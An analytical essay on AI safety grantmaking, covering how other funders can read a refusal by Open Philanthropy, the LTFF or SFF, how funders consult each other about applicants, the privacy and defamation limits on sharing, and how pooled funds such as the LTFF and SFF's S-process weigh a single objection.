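In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) states that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Like most funders, Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, very often because it was the wrong organisation for the work or had other priorities that quarter.

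Someone who doesn't know why a funder refused can still learn a little from the refusal, as the 24% and 26% in the table show, but not enough to justify the confident guesses that Muehlhauser complained about.

Habryka replied that people used to learn more when Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a grant, because Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation. They could roughly assume that most of Open Philanthropy's staff didn't think the grant was more cost-effective than the ones it did recommend. Now they needed to know what Good Ventures would accept. Muehlhauser answered that the assumption had never been true, because even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and they had never decided by majority vote. Habryka said he had meant something narrower. Until 2023, staff had told him that it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to refuse a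 grant that most of them thought was much better than average.

These accounts conflict less than the exchange suggests. If one grantmaker could turn down a project that colleagues liked, a refusal was a less reliable signal than Habryka implied, but it still reflected someone's view of the project's quality. After 2024 it could also reflect a donor's limits, and outsiders could not tell the two reasons apart.

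Right-of-centre AI policy was the clearest example. A commenter named Jason asked why Muehlhauser had mentioned recommending such work only to "several funders", and Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of it. Another commenter asked which kinds, but got no answer in the thread. Muehlhauser didn't think the restriction should change what people did. His team had looked for such projects for years, with access to millions of dollars for them, perhaps tens of millions, but had found only a few that were good enough. Habryka suspected that the team didn't meet many of the people who could do the work.

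If Muehlhauser was right, a group in this area that Open Philanthropy turned down had probably failed on quality after all, because other donors were looking for projects to fund. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures and told them about strong projects that Good Ventures wouldn't fund. Those donors could learn something from not hearing about a project, but other funders couldn't, because they didn't know what Open Philanthropy had recommended to whom.

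The other donors were also much smaller. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, after discounting grants that donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, where Habryka conceded that the share might be substantially lower. Open Philanthropy later put its 2024 total from other donors at over $100M. Habryka attributed roughly $600M a year to Good Ventures, which would make its share about 86% without that discount. On either figure, a project outside Good Ventures' limits had lost its best chance of a large grant, regardless of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of it.

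### How to read a refusal in 2026

Good Ventures has since relaxed some of these limits. In an October 1, 2025 update to *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy said the foundation was again open to digital minds research and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. A refusal in those areas is therefore somewhat more likely than in 2024 to be about the project. But outsiders still can't see how each case was decided, and the preferences of Coefficient's main donors still strongly influence its decisions.

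Moskovitz's money now reaches applicants by routes that Coefficient doesn't control. He paid for nearly half of what SFF's 2026 Main Round recommended, and he tentatively offered Lightcone Commons $10M over its first year if the first round went well. Habryka, who lost access to Good Ventures' money in 2024, runs Lightcone Commons, and different evaluators make the recommendations there. So an applicant whom Coefficient turns down may still get money from Moskovitz, and other funders shouldn't read Coefficient's refusal as his. He may still limit what his money supports, though, because Lightcone Commons lets each funder set restrictions.

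Refusals by these newer routes can also be ambiguous because reviewers lack time. Mowshowitz says that he and the other SFF recommenders faced over 200 applications in 2026, with a suggested workload of 30 hours. That comes to about nine minutes per application. He regularly spends much longer, but he thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He would also gladly have given his choices far more money than the round had. Some of SFF's refusals in 2026 therefore belong to Kotsenko's last category, where the project was fine but the money ran out.

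Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications to keep their workload manageable, and Mowshowitz planned to skip most of those outside his main interests. This should make the written evaluations more careful, but it also means a project can get no funding in a round even though hardly anyone assessed it. Another funder who sees only the result could easily mistake that for a refusal.

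## How funders ask each other about an applicant

A funder can clear up much of this uncertainty by asking whoever turned the project down. It first has to learn that the project was turned down, then find someone who knows why, and then decide how much weight to give the answer.

### From the form to the decision

Funders usually ask the applicant first. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since replaced, required charities to list the other funders they were approaching, ideally with how likely each was to pay. Charities also had to name funders who had already declined and guess why. An optional question covered "conspicuously absent" funders, meaning past supporters who weren't paying for the new work or had cut back. These funders may be the most useful to ask, because they have seen what the organisation did with their money.

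Applicants can leave out a refusal. A commenter under Linch's post on adverse selection proposed that every funder ask about earlier refusals, and expected the field's high trust to keep the answers honest. Another commenter thought applicants would gain little by hiding a refusal in such a small community. Linch liked the idea of a standard list of funders to ask about, but wasn't sure who should be on it. A refusal from the US National Science Foundation would mean little to the LTFF, while one from Lightspeed Grants, a funder much closer to the field, might matter.

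The answers also show a funder which other funders are worth contacting. In a Long-Term Future Fund question session in September 2023, Asya Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had helped run the LTFF, put the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and Open Philanthropy's applicants at around 10%. On that estimate, if the LTFF had asked Open Philanthropy about 40 strong applicants, it would have found that about 36 had not applied there. The overlap was low partly because Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research at the time.

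Sometimes the funder that first receives an application forwards it to another. In 2020 one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said that the fund sometimes did this with the applicant's permission, but had no systematic programme for finding its grantees further money. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* says that the team, which funds training and other capacity-building work, might forward an application "in a small number of cases", and only if the form had let the applicant choose whether to allow this. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals also asked applicants whether it could share their applications, in this case with other donors it advised.

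Open Philanthropy's team forwarded applications to funders who might be interested in paying, so those funders would hear mostly about promising projects and very little about ones to avoid. The 2026 handover to Lightcone Commons, by contrast, covered nearly every application that the Long-Term Future Fund was allowed to share, not just the ones it liked.

To learn about doubts, a funder normally has to ask other funders directly. *Long Term Future Fund*, a page in an unofficial archive of Scott Alexander's blog, quotes him on how he ran his small grant programme, ACX Grants. He could sometimes ask the big, experienced foundations whether they had seen an application. He let the LTFF judge AI-related applications, since it had volunteered and had more expertise and money than he did. Not every new funder knows people at the big foundations well enough to do either.

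Linch describes one case in which asking another funder clearly helped. The LTFF received an application flagged as having been rejected by another longtermist funder. Linch asked that funder about it and heard about serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, which mattered more than usual because the field was sensitive. The LTFF would have had trouble finding these problems from the application, and without the flag, Linch might not have known there was anybody to ask.

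A funder who gets a worrying reply about an applicant can still offer a grant on different terms. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, lists changes a grantmaker can ask for, such as shortening the grant period or making the second half depend on milestones. Such changes suit an applicant who once failed to deliver results, but they help much less with one who might do damage in the first month or who has lied.

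### How often funders ask

The best public evidence on how often funders ask each other about an applicant is a few comments from August 2023. Alexander asked under Linch's post why grantmakers didn't have a private Slack channel where one could post an applicant's name and others could reply privately with relevant thoughts. Linch answered that something like this was being prepared, but some logistical and legal details had to be sorted out first. Linch thought it could include the LTFF, its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure, Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams, Lightspeed and Manifund, and perhaps some European groups such as Longview. Universities, government bodies and individual rich donors would be harder to bring in.

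Caleb Parikh of the LTFF added that his fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been doing this "semi-systematically for about a year". He thought data protection and the sensitivity of the information would still make it hard for most applications. Manifund asked much less often. Austin Chen recalled checking with the LTFF or Lightspeed on 2 of about 20 grants, and he didn't ask more mostly because he didn't want to bother them.

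In 2023, one pair of funders regularly exchanged information, and a newer funder asked about one grant in ten. Nobody seems to have reported publicly whether the wider channel ever opened.

Funders' more recent descriptions are vaguer. Hazell says that part of the job at Coefficient was talking to grantmakers at other organisations so that they could advise each other on relevant grants. Hazell roughly estimates that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. With so few people, a grantmaker who has worked in the field for a while can message the right person directly, which may be why a formal channel never seemed urgent.

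A newcomer can't do that as easily. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the announcement of a public database of projects, says that experienced grantmakers share their real opinions in private conversations that new funders never hear. The announcement was promoting an alternative, but Chen's reluctance to bother people in 2023 also supports this claim. EA Funds gives coordination with other funders as one reason to donate through the Transformative AI Fund instead of alone, but doesn't describe how the fund will coordinate with them.

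The clearest change since 2023 is that whole applications now move between funders. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons imports them from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF. But an imported application doesn't necessarily include the previous evaluator's opinion, and no funder appears to have published a figure on queries since Chen's 2 in 20.

### When nobody asks

Linch gives two cases in which another funder went ahead without checking, and they point in different directions.

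In the first case, an application looked promising, but a few things in the applicant's history and past work made Linch slightly uneasy. Linch started investigating, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded it, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Linch considered this a good example of excessive caution, or even of caution that does more harm than good. Another commenter was glad to see it on the list because they had feared readers would conclude that the LTFF always had a good reason for not funding something.

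One good outcome can't show that the checks were pointless. If similar warning signs led to trouble in three cases out of ten, a funder who ignored them would still avoid trouble in the other seven. But the case does show what would have been lost if the project had been refused. Funders rarely learn this, because when they turn down a good project and nobody else funds it, usually nothing shows that they made a mistake.

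In the second case, several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, and the donors could move faster. The manager looked into the grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects. The manager doubted that some of the others would have met the fund's standard.

These donors had relied on the LTFF's judgement without finding out what it was. With the numbers from the last section's example, a donor who wrongly assumes that the first funder approved a proposal will put the chance that it's good at 72%, when the estimate should be 16% if the funder refused it on its merits. One short message would have corrected this. Even a commenter called Yellow, who objected to most private sharing of opinions about applicants, agreed that a donor who reasons this way ought to check.

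The donors thought they were adding speed, and it was a real advantage. Speed is also why funders who know whom to ask about an applicant often don't ask.

### Delay, interruptions and the $50,000 line

In the same discussion, Chen explained why he checked so rarely. Each extra step makes the applicant wait longer for an answer and for the money. A query also interrupts two people: the sender, who has to put the application aside and come back to it later, and the recipient, who has to stop doing something else. Grantmakers don't have much time to spare. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals wait too long or get turned down, mostly because there weren't enough people to evaluate them.

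Asking more people makes the delay worse. Even if a funder sends all its queries at once, it has to wait for the slowest reply, and somebody may be ill or on holiday. If each colleague independently has an 80% chance of answering within two days, a funder that asks five has only a 33% chance of hearing from all of them in that time.

Chen suggested that the funder set a deadline by announcing that it will approve the grant in 48 hours unless it hears otherwise. That limits the delay, but it's hard to tell whether a colleague who doesn't reply has no concerns or hasn't opened the message.

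A 48-hour wait also matters more to some funders than to others. It could add 40% to BlueDot's average decision time on its smallest grants, but it would make little difference to Coefficient, which, according to Manifund, promises decisions within three months on its open calls for capacity-building work.

Funders that work in rounds can consult colleagues more easily because they can send one list of, say, 40 candidates and ask colleagues to mark any that worry them. This interrupts colleagues once instead of 40 times. A funder with rolling applications has to ask about each project as it comes up. It could save up its queries for a week and send them together, but then the first applicant on the list would wait an extra week.

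Chen thought checking was worthwhile for large grants, and gave $50,000 as an example threshold. That would exempt many grants. The LTFF's lifetime average grant was about $43,000, Manifund's average per project in 2026 is about the same, and BlueDot's average is around $7,000. In SFF's 2026 Main Round the average was about $549,000, so nearly all the money there would be above the threshold. But the grants under $50,000 are mostly starter grants, where the unilateralist's curse is strongest.

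### A long round with little outside information

SFF seems to be the funder best placed to ask other funders about an applicant. It makes large grants in rounds, and in 2026 more than five months passed between the application deadline and the published recommendations. It has also asked applicants directly about earlier refusals.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender who judged applications in that year's round complains that recommenders don't by default get the information that professional grantmakers have about organisations. Most recommenders were new to the role, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The recommender also wrote that "you can't really coordinate with other funders" and suspected that SFF wasn't set up to deal with adverse selection.

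This account comes from one recommender, who expected most of the others to be less pessimistic, but a second recommender from the same round endorsed all of it. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, posted a reply with several corrections, including that recommenders did divide the applications among themselves and had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200. He didn't dispute the points about outside information or coordination.

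Recommenders may lack information about other funders' plans as well as about risk. According to the same recommender, colleagues paid too little attention to funging, which here means that an SFF grant may just replace money that Good Ventures would have given. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the organisations it fully supports and pay for good projects that it won't fund. A recommender who can't find out what Good Ventures plans to do can't easily do this, and may put hundreds of thousands of dollars into something that would have happened anyway.

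Lack of time is evidently not the only obstacle. Recommenders serve part-time for one round, and many probably don't know whom to ask at Coefficient or Longview. The recommender thought the lack of information was one of the easier problems to solve. For example, SFC could send a single list of applicants to the other large funders at the start of each round and pass their answers on to its recommenders.

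### Whether a check pays for itself

Linch's cases moved Chen slightly towards checking more often, but he doubted that Manifund should put much effort into the problem. As with his two imaginary sets of 100 projects, he reasoned that extra screening stops some harmful projects but also discourages some good ones, so its value depends on whether the harm prevented outweighs the good lost.

Suppose a check with other funders stops 75% of harmful projects and 25% of good ones. A good project might be lost because a colleague has mistaken doubts, or because the applicant gives up and takes another job. A worse check might stop just as many harmful projects but lose 40% of the good ones. In each set, the projects not listed in the table have an effect close to zero.

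| Set of 100 projects | Fund everything | Check that loses 25% of good projects | Check that loses 40% of good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worth +1,000 and four worth −100 each | 600 | 650 | 500 |
| Two worth +1,000 each and three worth −1,000 each | −1,000 | 750 | 450 |

These figures are averages, since a check can't stop a quarter of one project. In the first set, the better check prevents 300 units of harm and loses 250 units of good, so it gains only 50. It would break even if it lost 30% of the good projects. In the second set, the better check gains 1,750 units, and even the clumsy check is far better than none.

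The gain from asking also has to exceed the effort. If the funder asks about all 100 projects because it can't tell beforehand which ones matter, each query is worth an average of half a unit in the first set and 17.5 units in the second. Chen's intuition that the world resembles the first set would justify rarely asking, even if every query helped a little. Neither he nor Jeff Kaufman, who had objected that a grant can do more damage than a failed investment, offered data on which set is more realistic.

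Kaufman's objection does raise a problem with the $50,000 line, which is based on the size of the grant. His two examples, a combative outreach worker and somebody who shows poor judgement about spreading dangerous information, could each do a lot of harm with a $20,000 grant. A $100,000 grant for pure mathematics might do nothing worse than waste the money. A funder that can make only a few queries would probably do better to ask about every project that deals with politicians, the press or dangerous information, however small the grant, and skip most of the others.

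## What may be passed on, and what applicants are told

A funder asked about an applicant has to decide how much it can properly say. In August 2023, Linch and two commenters, Yellow and Tiresias, argued about this under the post on adverse selection. They were discussing the "whisper network", their term for private messages between funders that the applicant never sees.

### Which facts and opinions to share

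| What the first funder knows | Linch | Tiresias | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its verdict: the proposal fell below its bar | Keep private | Keep private | Keep private; others should decide for themselves |
| That it once gave the applicant a grant | Share, unless it promised anonymity | No view given | Publish what large grants achieved |
| Poor results from that grant, in published work | Keep private | Share, if the funder assessed the work itself | Publish if the grant was large; ignore a single failure on a small one |
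| Poor results from that grant, in unpublished work | Share | Share, on the same condition | As above |
| An outside expert's opinion | Share, if the other funder doesn't know the field | Keep private | Keep private |
| A concern about character | Share the information if its source agrees, otherwise only the judgement | Share, if reasonably verified | Publish serious misconduct; share privately only in rare borderline cases |
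| Something the applicant said in confidence | Keep private | No view given | No view given |

Everyone would hold back a bare verdict, which would be of little use to other funders anyway.

They differ over published work. Linch reasons that a funder who knows AI safety can read a technical AI safety paper as well as the LTFF can, so it doesn't need anyone else's opinion. That assumes the funder has time to read the paper, but an SFF recommender with a suggested 30 hours for a whole round may not. The first funder could help by sending a link to the work without giving its opinion.

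The disagreement about experts is harder to settle. Linch gives two invented examples of opinions worth passing on. One, about asteroid research, is close to the LTFF's case of the academic whose supposedly new work was already common. In the other, an applicant cites papers in the top journals of a field where insiders know that the journals are easy to get into and the best work appears at conferences or in books. An outsider could easily miss either problem. Linch was a little cynical about how much time and skill other funders have for such checks, and wouldn't have been too surprised to find the same mistake in one of Linch's own past grants.

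Yellow thought it would be bad for such judgements to spread privately, especially when they came from an acquaintance. Tiresias wanted each funder to find its own experts. The worry is reasonable, because if three funders hear the same scientist's opinion, their agreement rests on one person. But both of Linch's examples are specific claims that a new funder could check with one phone call. The first funder can pass on the claim, make clear that it came from one person, and suggest asking someone else.

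Linch gives the example of an applicant who told a funder in confidence that they didn't finish a project because of a family tragedy. If the funder mentions the unfinished project to others but keeps the tragedy secret, the applicant looks unreliable. It would be fairer to mention neither, or to ask the applicant for permission to explain.

Linch also set a much higher bar for passing on doubts about competence than for doubts about character. But the line between the two is unclear. Linch placed both the disguised capabilities research and the unrigorous applicant somewhere in between, and a funder who wants to share a doubt about someone's ability could often describe it as a doubt about their honesty.

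### From a rumour to a refusal

One application to the LTFF sounded promising, but another manager at the fund flagged rumours about the applicant. Linch investigated and found enough problems with the applicant's integrity or character to decide against recommending the grant. Linch's post disguises the details and gives only general examples of such problems: credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to people at work or broken contracts. Linch doesn't say whether anyone asked the applicant about the rumours.

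The investigation matters because many rumours may be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a serious problem, and rumours circulate about 30 of them and 50 of the others. Then 30 of the 80 rumours, or 38%, are true. If investigations reach the right conclusion nine times in ten, they will find against 27 of the 30 applicants with a real problem and 5 of the 50 without one, so 84% of the adverse findings are correct. A funder that repeated the rumours without investigating would harm 50 innocent applicants instead of 5.

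Other funders therefore need the finding more than the rumour. But if the people who gave the information don't want it passed on, Linch's rule leaves the first funder with only a judgement to share, without the evidence, which can start an information cascade. The funder can make the judgement more useful without naming anyone by saying how many people it heard from independently, whether it saw documents, and whether the applicant had a chance to reply. If the whole case depends on one angry former colleague, the next funder will at least know there was only one source.

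Yellow thought funders should publicly call out plagiarism and faked data. Yellow saw more of a case for private messages about vaguer concerns, but asked why other funders shouldn't judge for themselves if nobody had properly verified the concern. This leaves very few cases for the whisper network. For example, someone harmed at work may agree to a discreet warning but not to a public accusation, and dropping the matter would leave the next funder with no warning.

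### Five reasons for not publishing refusals

Linch gave five reasons why the LTFF often couldn't publish its grounds for turning a project down:

- The assessment may include private information.
- Writing up the reasons takes time, may be politically unwise, and can look like a powerful organisation attacking someone with much less power.
- Publication would give too much weight to highly subjective choices, and could start an information cascade.
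- Other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF refused a project, and applicants don't always tell them.
- Sharing negative information would make applying more costly, and could discourage promising people.

The fact that other funders don't ask explains why the information fails to spread. If anything, it's a reason to publish.

Yellow objected that these reasons also count against private sharing. Information too private or unkind to publish would rarely be fit to share among funders, and the applicant can't see or answer what the funders say.

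On private information, Yellow is right. In fact, Linch's own wording refers to information that the LTFF couldn't share with other funders.

The objection is weaker when applied to time and hostility, because a two-line private message takes a few minutes, while a public explanation has to be written carefully enough to withstand hostile readers. A private message also spares the applicant embarrassment in front of friends and employers. But funders still have more power than the applicant, who may lose more from criticism sent to five potential funders than from criticism read by five thousand people who would never fund them.

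Yellow thought it was worse for subjective judgements to spread privately than publicly. One good argument for this is that people can correct a public mistake. Dawn Drescher of AI Safety Impact Markets gave a hypothetical example in the same thread, in which people gossip that someone is a drug addict and a long-term flatmate explains that the person only takes tiny doses of LSD. The flatmate couldn't correct the gossip if it stayed between two funders. But a published judgement can influence every funder before any of them has formed a view, whereas a private answer influences only the funder who asked.

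If private sharing deters fewer applicants than publication would, that may be partly because applicants don't know about it. Yellow had a point in thinking that keeping them unaware makes the practice worse.

The main advantages of private sharing are that it takes little effort and avoids public embarrassment. Those are good enough reasons to answer another funder's question about a specific project or to warn of serious harm, but much weaker reasons to circulate mild doubts nobody asked about.

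### What applicants hear

Sam Hilton, who comments as weeatquince, asked whether the LTFF gave unsuccessful applicants short explanations like the ones in Linch's post. Hilton suggested that these explanations could also help other funders, who could ask applicants for them. When funders had asked Hilton where else an application had been sent and what had happened, Hilton had been able to tell them both what the feedback was and which parts of it seemed right.

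Linch replied that in most such cases the LTFF didn't give reasons in that much detail, and was a bit sad about this but thought it was probably right. Linch would have loved to give more feedback with about three times as many grantmakers, but eight other things came first, including faster decisions, more people looking at each application, and feedback for the most promising applicants. Staffing wasn't the only obstacle. Linch had once written fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but was persuaded not to send it, and later thought that advice was probably right.

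Hilton agreed that feedback takes time, but had also said that if funders had a private channel, Hilton wouldn't be comfortable with them telling each other things they weren't willing to tell the applicant. Linch thanked Hilton for this without saying whether the LTFF would follow such a rule. Staff shortages are a good reason for not writing to every rejected applicant, but they don't justify breaking Hilton's rule, which applies only when a funder has already written or said something to a colleague. Forwarding two sentences to the applicant takes very little time. The more serious drawbacks are that the applicant may argue or work out who complained, and that people may become less frank.

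Other funders tell unsuccessful applicants even less. According to its FAQ, updated in March 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding. Charities rejected by funders with a similar policy had to guess the reason when SFF's old form asked why they had been turned down.

Applicants may want criticism more than funders expect. Most of the people Drescher had talked to didn't see public criticism of their plans as a drawback, because they wanted to improve the plans and refusals rarely came with feedback. These people were probably less shy than most, since they were talking to the co-founder of a public funding platform. Drescher added that some public explanations of refusals would help the applicant. If a funder wrote that it had refused a project because it couldn't find an expert to assess it, other funders would know not to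 count the refusal against the project.

Austin Chen of Manifund proposed that funders discuss applicants in a channel that anyone could read but only funders could post in, which would satisfy Hilton. Restricting who could post would keep the discussion useful, and 97% of the time Chen would be happy to share his thoughts with the applicant and everyone else. Applicants would know what to respond to, though they would have to respond outside the channel.

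But the other 3% probably includes most of the worries about character and anything told in confidence. These are the cases where asking another funder is most likely to prevent harm, so funders would still need a private way to discuss them. And once readers were used to seeing comments on almost everyone, they might wonder about an applicant without any.

### Data protection and defamation

Funders also have legal duties to applicants. Effective Ventures is a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally host the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its *Privacy Policy*, last updated in March 2026, covers EA Funds and defines personal information as information that can identify a person or link directly to one. By that definition, a Slack message about trouble with John Smith's last project is personal information, and so is a formal assessment of him.

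The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal information. Possible bases include the person's consent and a "legitimate interest" of the organisation or somebody else, provided that the person's own interests and rights don't override it. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* lists much the same bases for the European Union and the UK. A funder may therefore sometimes share information without the applicant's consent, but it has to weigh the reason for sharing against the effect on the applicant. For example, a funder has a strong reason to share credible evidence of faked data with a colleague who is about to pay for the applicant's next study, but only a weak reason to post a vague rumour to a channel with 30 members.

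Some information has extra protection, such as details of a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs, sex life or criminal offences. Effective Ventures generally asks for explicit consent before using it, but may rely on other grounds, such as protecting people from harm. Concerns about an applicant's character can easily involve such information, and so can a family tragedy if the applicant mentioned an illness when explaining it.

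People covered by the UK GDPR may also have the right to get a copy of their information, correct it, and in some circumstances object to its use. Effective Ventures warns that it may limit these rights if responding would reveal personal information about someone else. An applicant who asked might therefore learn the substance of a colleague's warning but not the colleague's name. This partly answers Yellow's complaint that the applicant can't see or answer private remarks. But the applicant has to guess which funder to ask, and would probably be asking after the decision. The right could also encourage funders to phone each other instead of writing, leaving no record to correct.

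In the United States, the rights depend on the state. According to Coefficient Giving, residents of certain states, such as Minnesota and Oregon, can ask for a list of the specific third parties that received their personal data, subject to some restrictions. Residents of Delaware and Maryland can ask only for the categories of third parties. The list leaves out individual people, so it might show that Coefficient had sent something to another foundation, but not to a private donor. Where the law gives no such right, Coefficient might not fulfil a request.

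Sending personal information abroad adds another duty. Effective Ventures uses officially approved contracts, among other measures, when it shares such information with people outside the UK. GACD (2025), a London-based alliance of health research funders that runs joint calls for applications, uses data sharing agreements and technical safeguards. A group with fixed members and regular calls for applications can set these up once, but they would be a lot of paperwork for a quick question to an acquaintance at an American fund. Caleb Parikh said in 2023 that data protection made it hard to consult other funders about most applications. He didn't go into detail, but duties like these would explain it.

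Defamation is a separate risk, because an accusation of fraud or plagiarism can ruin a career. English law gives a defence called qualified privilege to an honest statement made to someone with a legitimate interest in hearing it, which is one reason employers can write frank references. The defence fails if the writer acted from malice, and it usually doesn't cover a statement published to everyone. Many American states have similar rules. A funder therefore takes less legal risk by answering a colleague who is considering a grant than by publishing the same accusation, and Yellow's objection doesn't account for this difference. The protection weakens as the conversation includes more people who aren't making a decision about the applicant.

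### What applicants agree to

Funders' notices and forms differ in how much choice they give applicants. Coefficient Giving's policy, updated on July 1, 2026, allows it to "occasionally" share personal information with its funding partners and others. The funder may also disclose information to investigate or prevent suspected fraud or other wrongdoing, or to protect other people's safety. The policy doesn't give applicants a yes-or-no choice about these disclosures, though some can object under their local laws.

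Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team gave applicants more choice. It needed their permission to forward an application to another funder, and it let them mark information as confidential to staff, so that the few outside advisers who saw applications by default would not see that information. An applicant to Coefficient today would need to read both the general policy and the specific programme's form to know how their information may be shared.

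Effective Ventures is more open about the information it receives about people than about the information it shares. It tells people in its notice that other organisations may pass on information about them, and that it may ask trusted informal advisers to help assess a grant application. It may also suggest people for funding at organisations it is assisting. The notice has no specific clause about warning another funder against an applicant, though it has a general exception for legal duties and cases where other people need protection. The LTFF asked applicants on its form for permission to share their applications, which covered the handover to Lightcone Commons more clearly than the general notice did.

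The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) old form for charities required applicants to let SFF share their full applications with any funder that SFF's advisers thought might be interested. The form also mentioned funders who might want to judge a charity's past work when making other decisions. SFF had reserved a right to share applications with other funders since at least its *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2*. In May 2025, SFF made sharing routine with one partner, the Effective Institutions Project, which works to improve the decisions of powerful institutions. The partner made its own funding decisions and expected to recommend $5M to $15M for SFF applicants that year.

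Proposals on Manifund are already public, so other funders can read them without anyone passing them on. It is unclear what happens there to people's private opinions of a proposal. Chen, speaking only for himself, estimates that he would be happy to publish 97% of his.

A simpler approach is to ask applicants for permission. The application form of the Meta Charity Funding Circle, a donor group in a neighbouring field, has a yes-or-no question about sharing the application with other interested funders. Saying yes would help most applicants, because those funders might pay for their projects. But like SFF's compulsory permission, this permission covers the application and not the first funder's opinion of it, which a funder worried about harm needs more.

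The Survival and Flourishing Fund's old form treated evaluations separately from the application itself. It promised not to share evaluations further without permission, except for anonymised scores, and had optional questions about whether reviewers could publish their scores and written comments. Neither permission covered the application. An applicant who agreed to both could have read any criticism that reviewers published, as could anyone else. The form said that some reviewers might be very sympathetic to a refusal, but that others might look more favourably on applicants who agreed to wider sharing, because outsiders could then check their claims, so an applicant who badly needed the money might not have felt free to refuse.

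## How pooled funds treat an objection

Someone who gives away their own money can decide alone how much weight to give a warning about an applicant. In a pooled fund, several people decide how to spend shared money, so the fund's rules determine how much one person's objection counts. The LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose very different rules. The LTFF's managers voted and tried to agree. SFF's recommenders each support the projects they like best, and the other recommenders can't stop them. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's rounds refused to arrange some grants that recommenders wanted, and some of the recommenders protested.

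### Voting and discussion at the LTFF

In April 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced 23 grants totaling $923,150, which they had chosen by "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". Independent votes protect a fund against information cascades if managers vote before they hear each other's verdicts. Discussion then lets a worried manager explain a danger that the others have missed.

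The effect of one very negative vote depends on how a fund combines the votes. Suppose a fund's six managers score each project from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (outstanding), and the fund pays for any project that averages at least 2.

| Scores from the six managers | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five give +3, one gives −5 | 1.7 | Refused |
| Five give +4, one gives −5 | 2.5 | Funded |
| One gives +5, five give 0 | 0.8 | Refused |
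| One gives +5, five give −3 | −1.7 | Refused |

In the first row, a single objector stops a project that everyone else likes, without having a formal veto. In the second, the others are enthusiastic enough to outweigh the objection. The third row shows a drawback of this system, since a manager who sees something exceptional in a project can't get it funded if the rest are indifferent. If the fund used the median score instead of the average, the lone −5 would make no difference in either of the first two rows.

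Averaging also rewards people who use extreme scores. A manager who gives −5 to everything they dislike has more influence than a colleague who rarely goes below −1, even if the colleague's judgement is better.

Discussion can change the scores. One of the 2019 grants was $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was trying to define and limit the side effects of an AI system's actions. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the public explanation, doubted that this line of research would get far. His other worry was a mild form of downside risk, that the work could draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious. So he talked to other researchers whose judgement he trusted, and they were excited about the work. He thought he would have recommended a smaller grant or none without their endorsement.

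Seeking agreement didn't guarantee that several managers knew a project well. The manager most excited about a grant usually explained it, and some explanations rested largely on their own impression. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers because he found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He also cited another researcher's recommendation for one of them. A committee can easily go along with an enthusiast when nobody else has a view, so shared decisions are a better check on projects that someone already objects to than on projects that only one person has examined.

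The managers' choices weren't final. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which made the payments, still had to check that each grant was practical and fitted the Centre's charitable purposes. So the people who choose grants and the organisation that makes them can have separate reasons to refuse. SFF has a similar division between its recommenders and the company that runs the rounds.

### How the S-process divides the money

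The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", so named because its software simulates many ways a funder could delegate money to the recommenders. Many of the details below come from the 2021 round. Mowshowitz, who took part that year and in 2026, says the core process has stayed the same apart from a new preliminary round.

1. The funder chooses a group of recommenders. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn used several criteria and some randomness, partly to get a variety of views.
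2. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and the group votes on them. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about a project but can't give it money.
3. Each recommender draws a value curve for each project, which shows how much good an extra dollar would do. The 2021 software had three settings for this: the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between.
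4. The recommenders meet to discuss the projects. The software points out where they disagree most, and they can revise their curves until a deadline.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how useful it would be to trust each of them with more money. These determine the recommenders' budgets. In 2021 the largest was about twice the smallest.
6. The software gives the money away in turns of $1,000. On each turn, a virtual copy of one recommender gives to whichever project that recommender now values most, taking into account what the project has already received. This continues until the budgets run out.

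The recommenders never vote on whether to fund a project. In 2025 the process also let the funder adjust the final amounts.

### One supporter and five opponents

Suppose six recommenders have $100,000 each and are considering two projects, a training course and an advocacy campaign. All six value the course's first dollar at 8 and think the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $800,000. Five of them think the campaign would do harm. The sixth, Ana, thinks it's excellent. She values its first dollar at 10 and thinks the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000.

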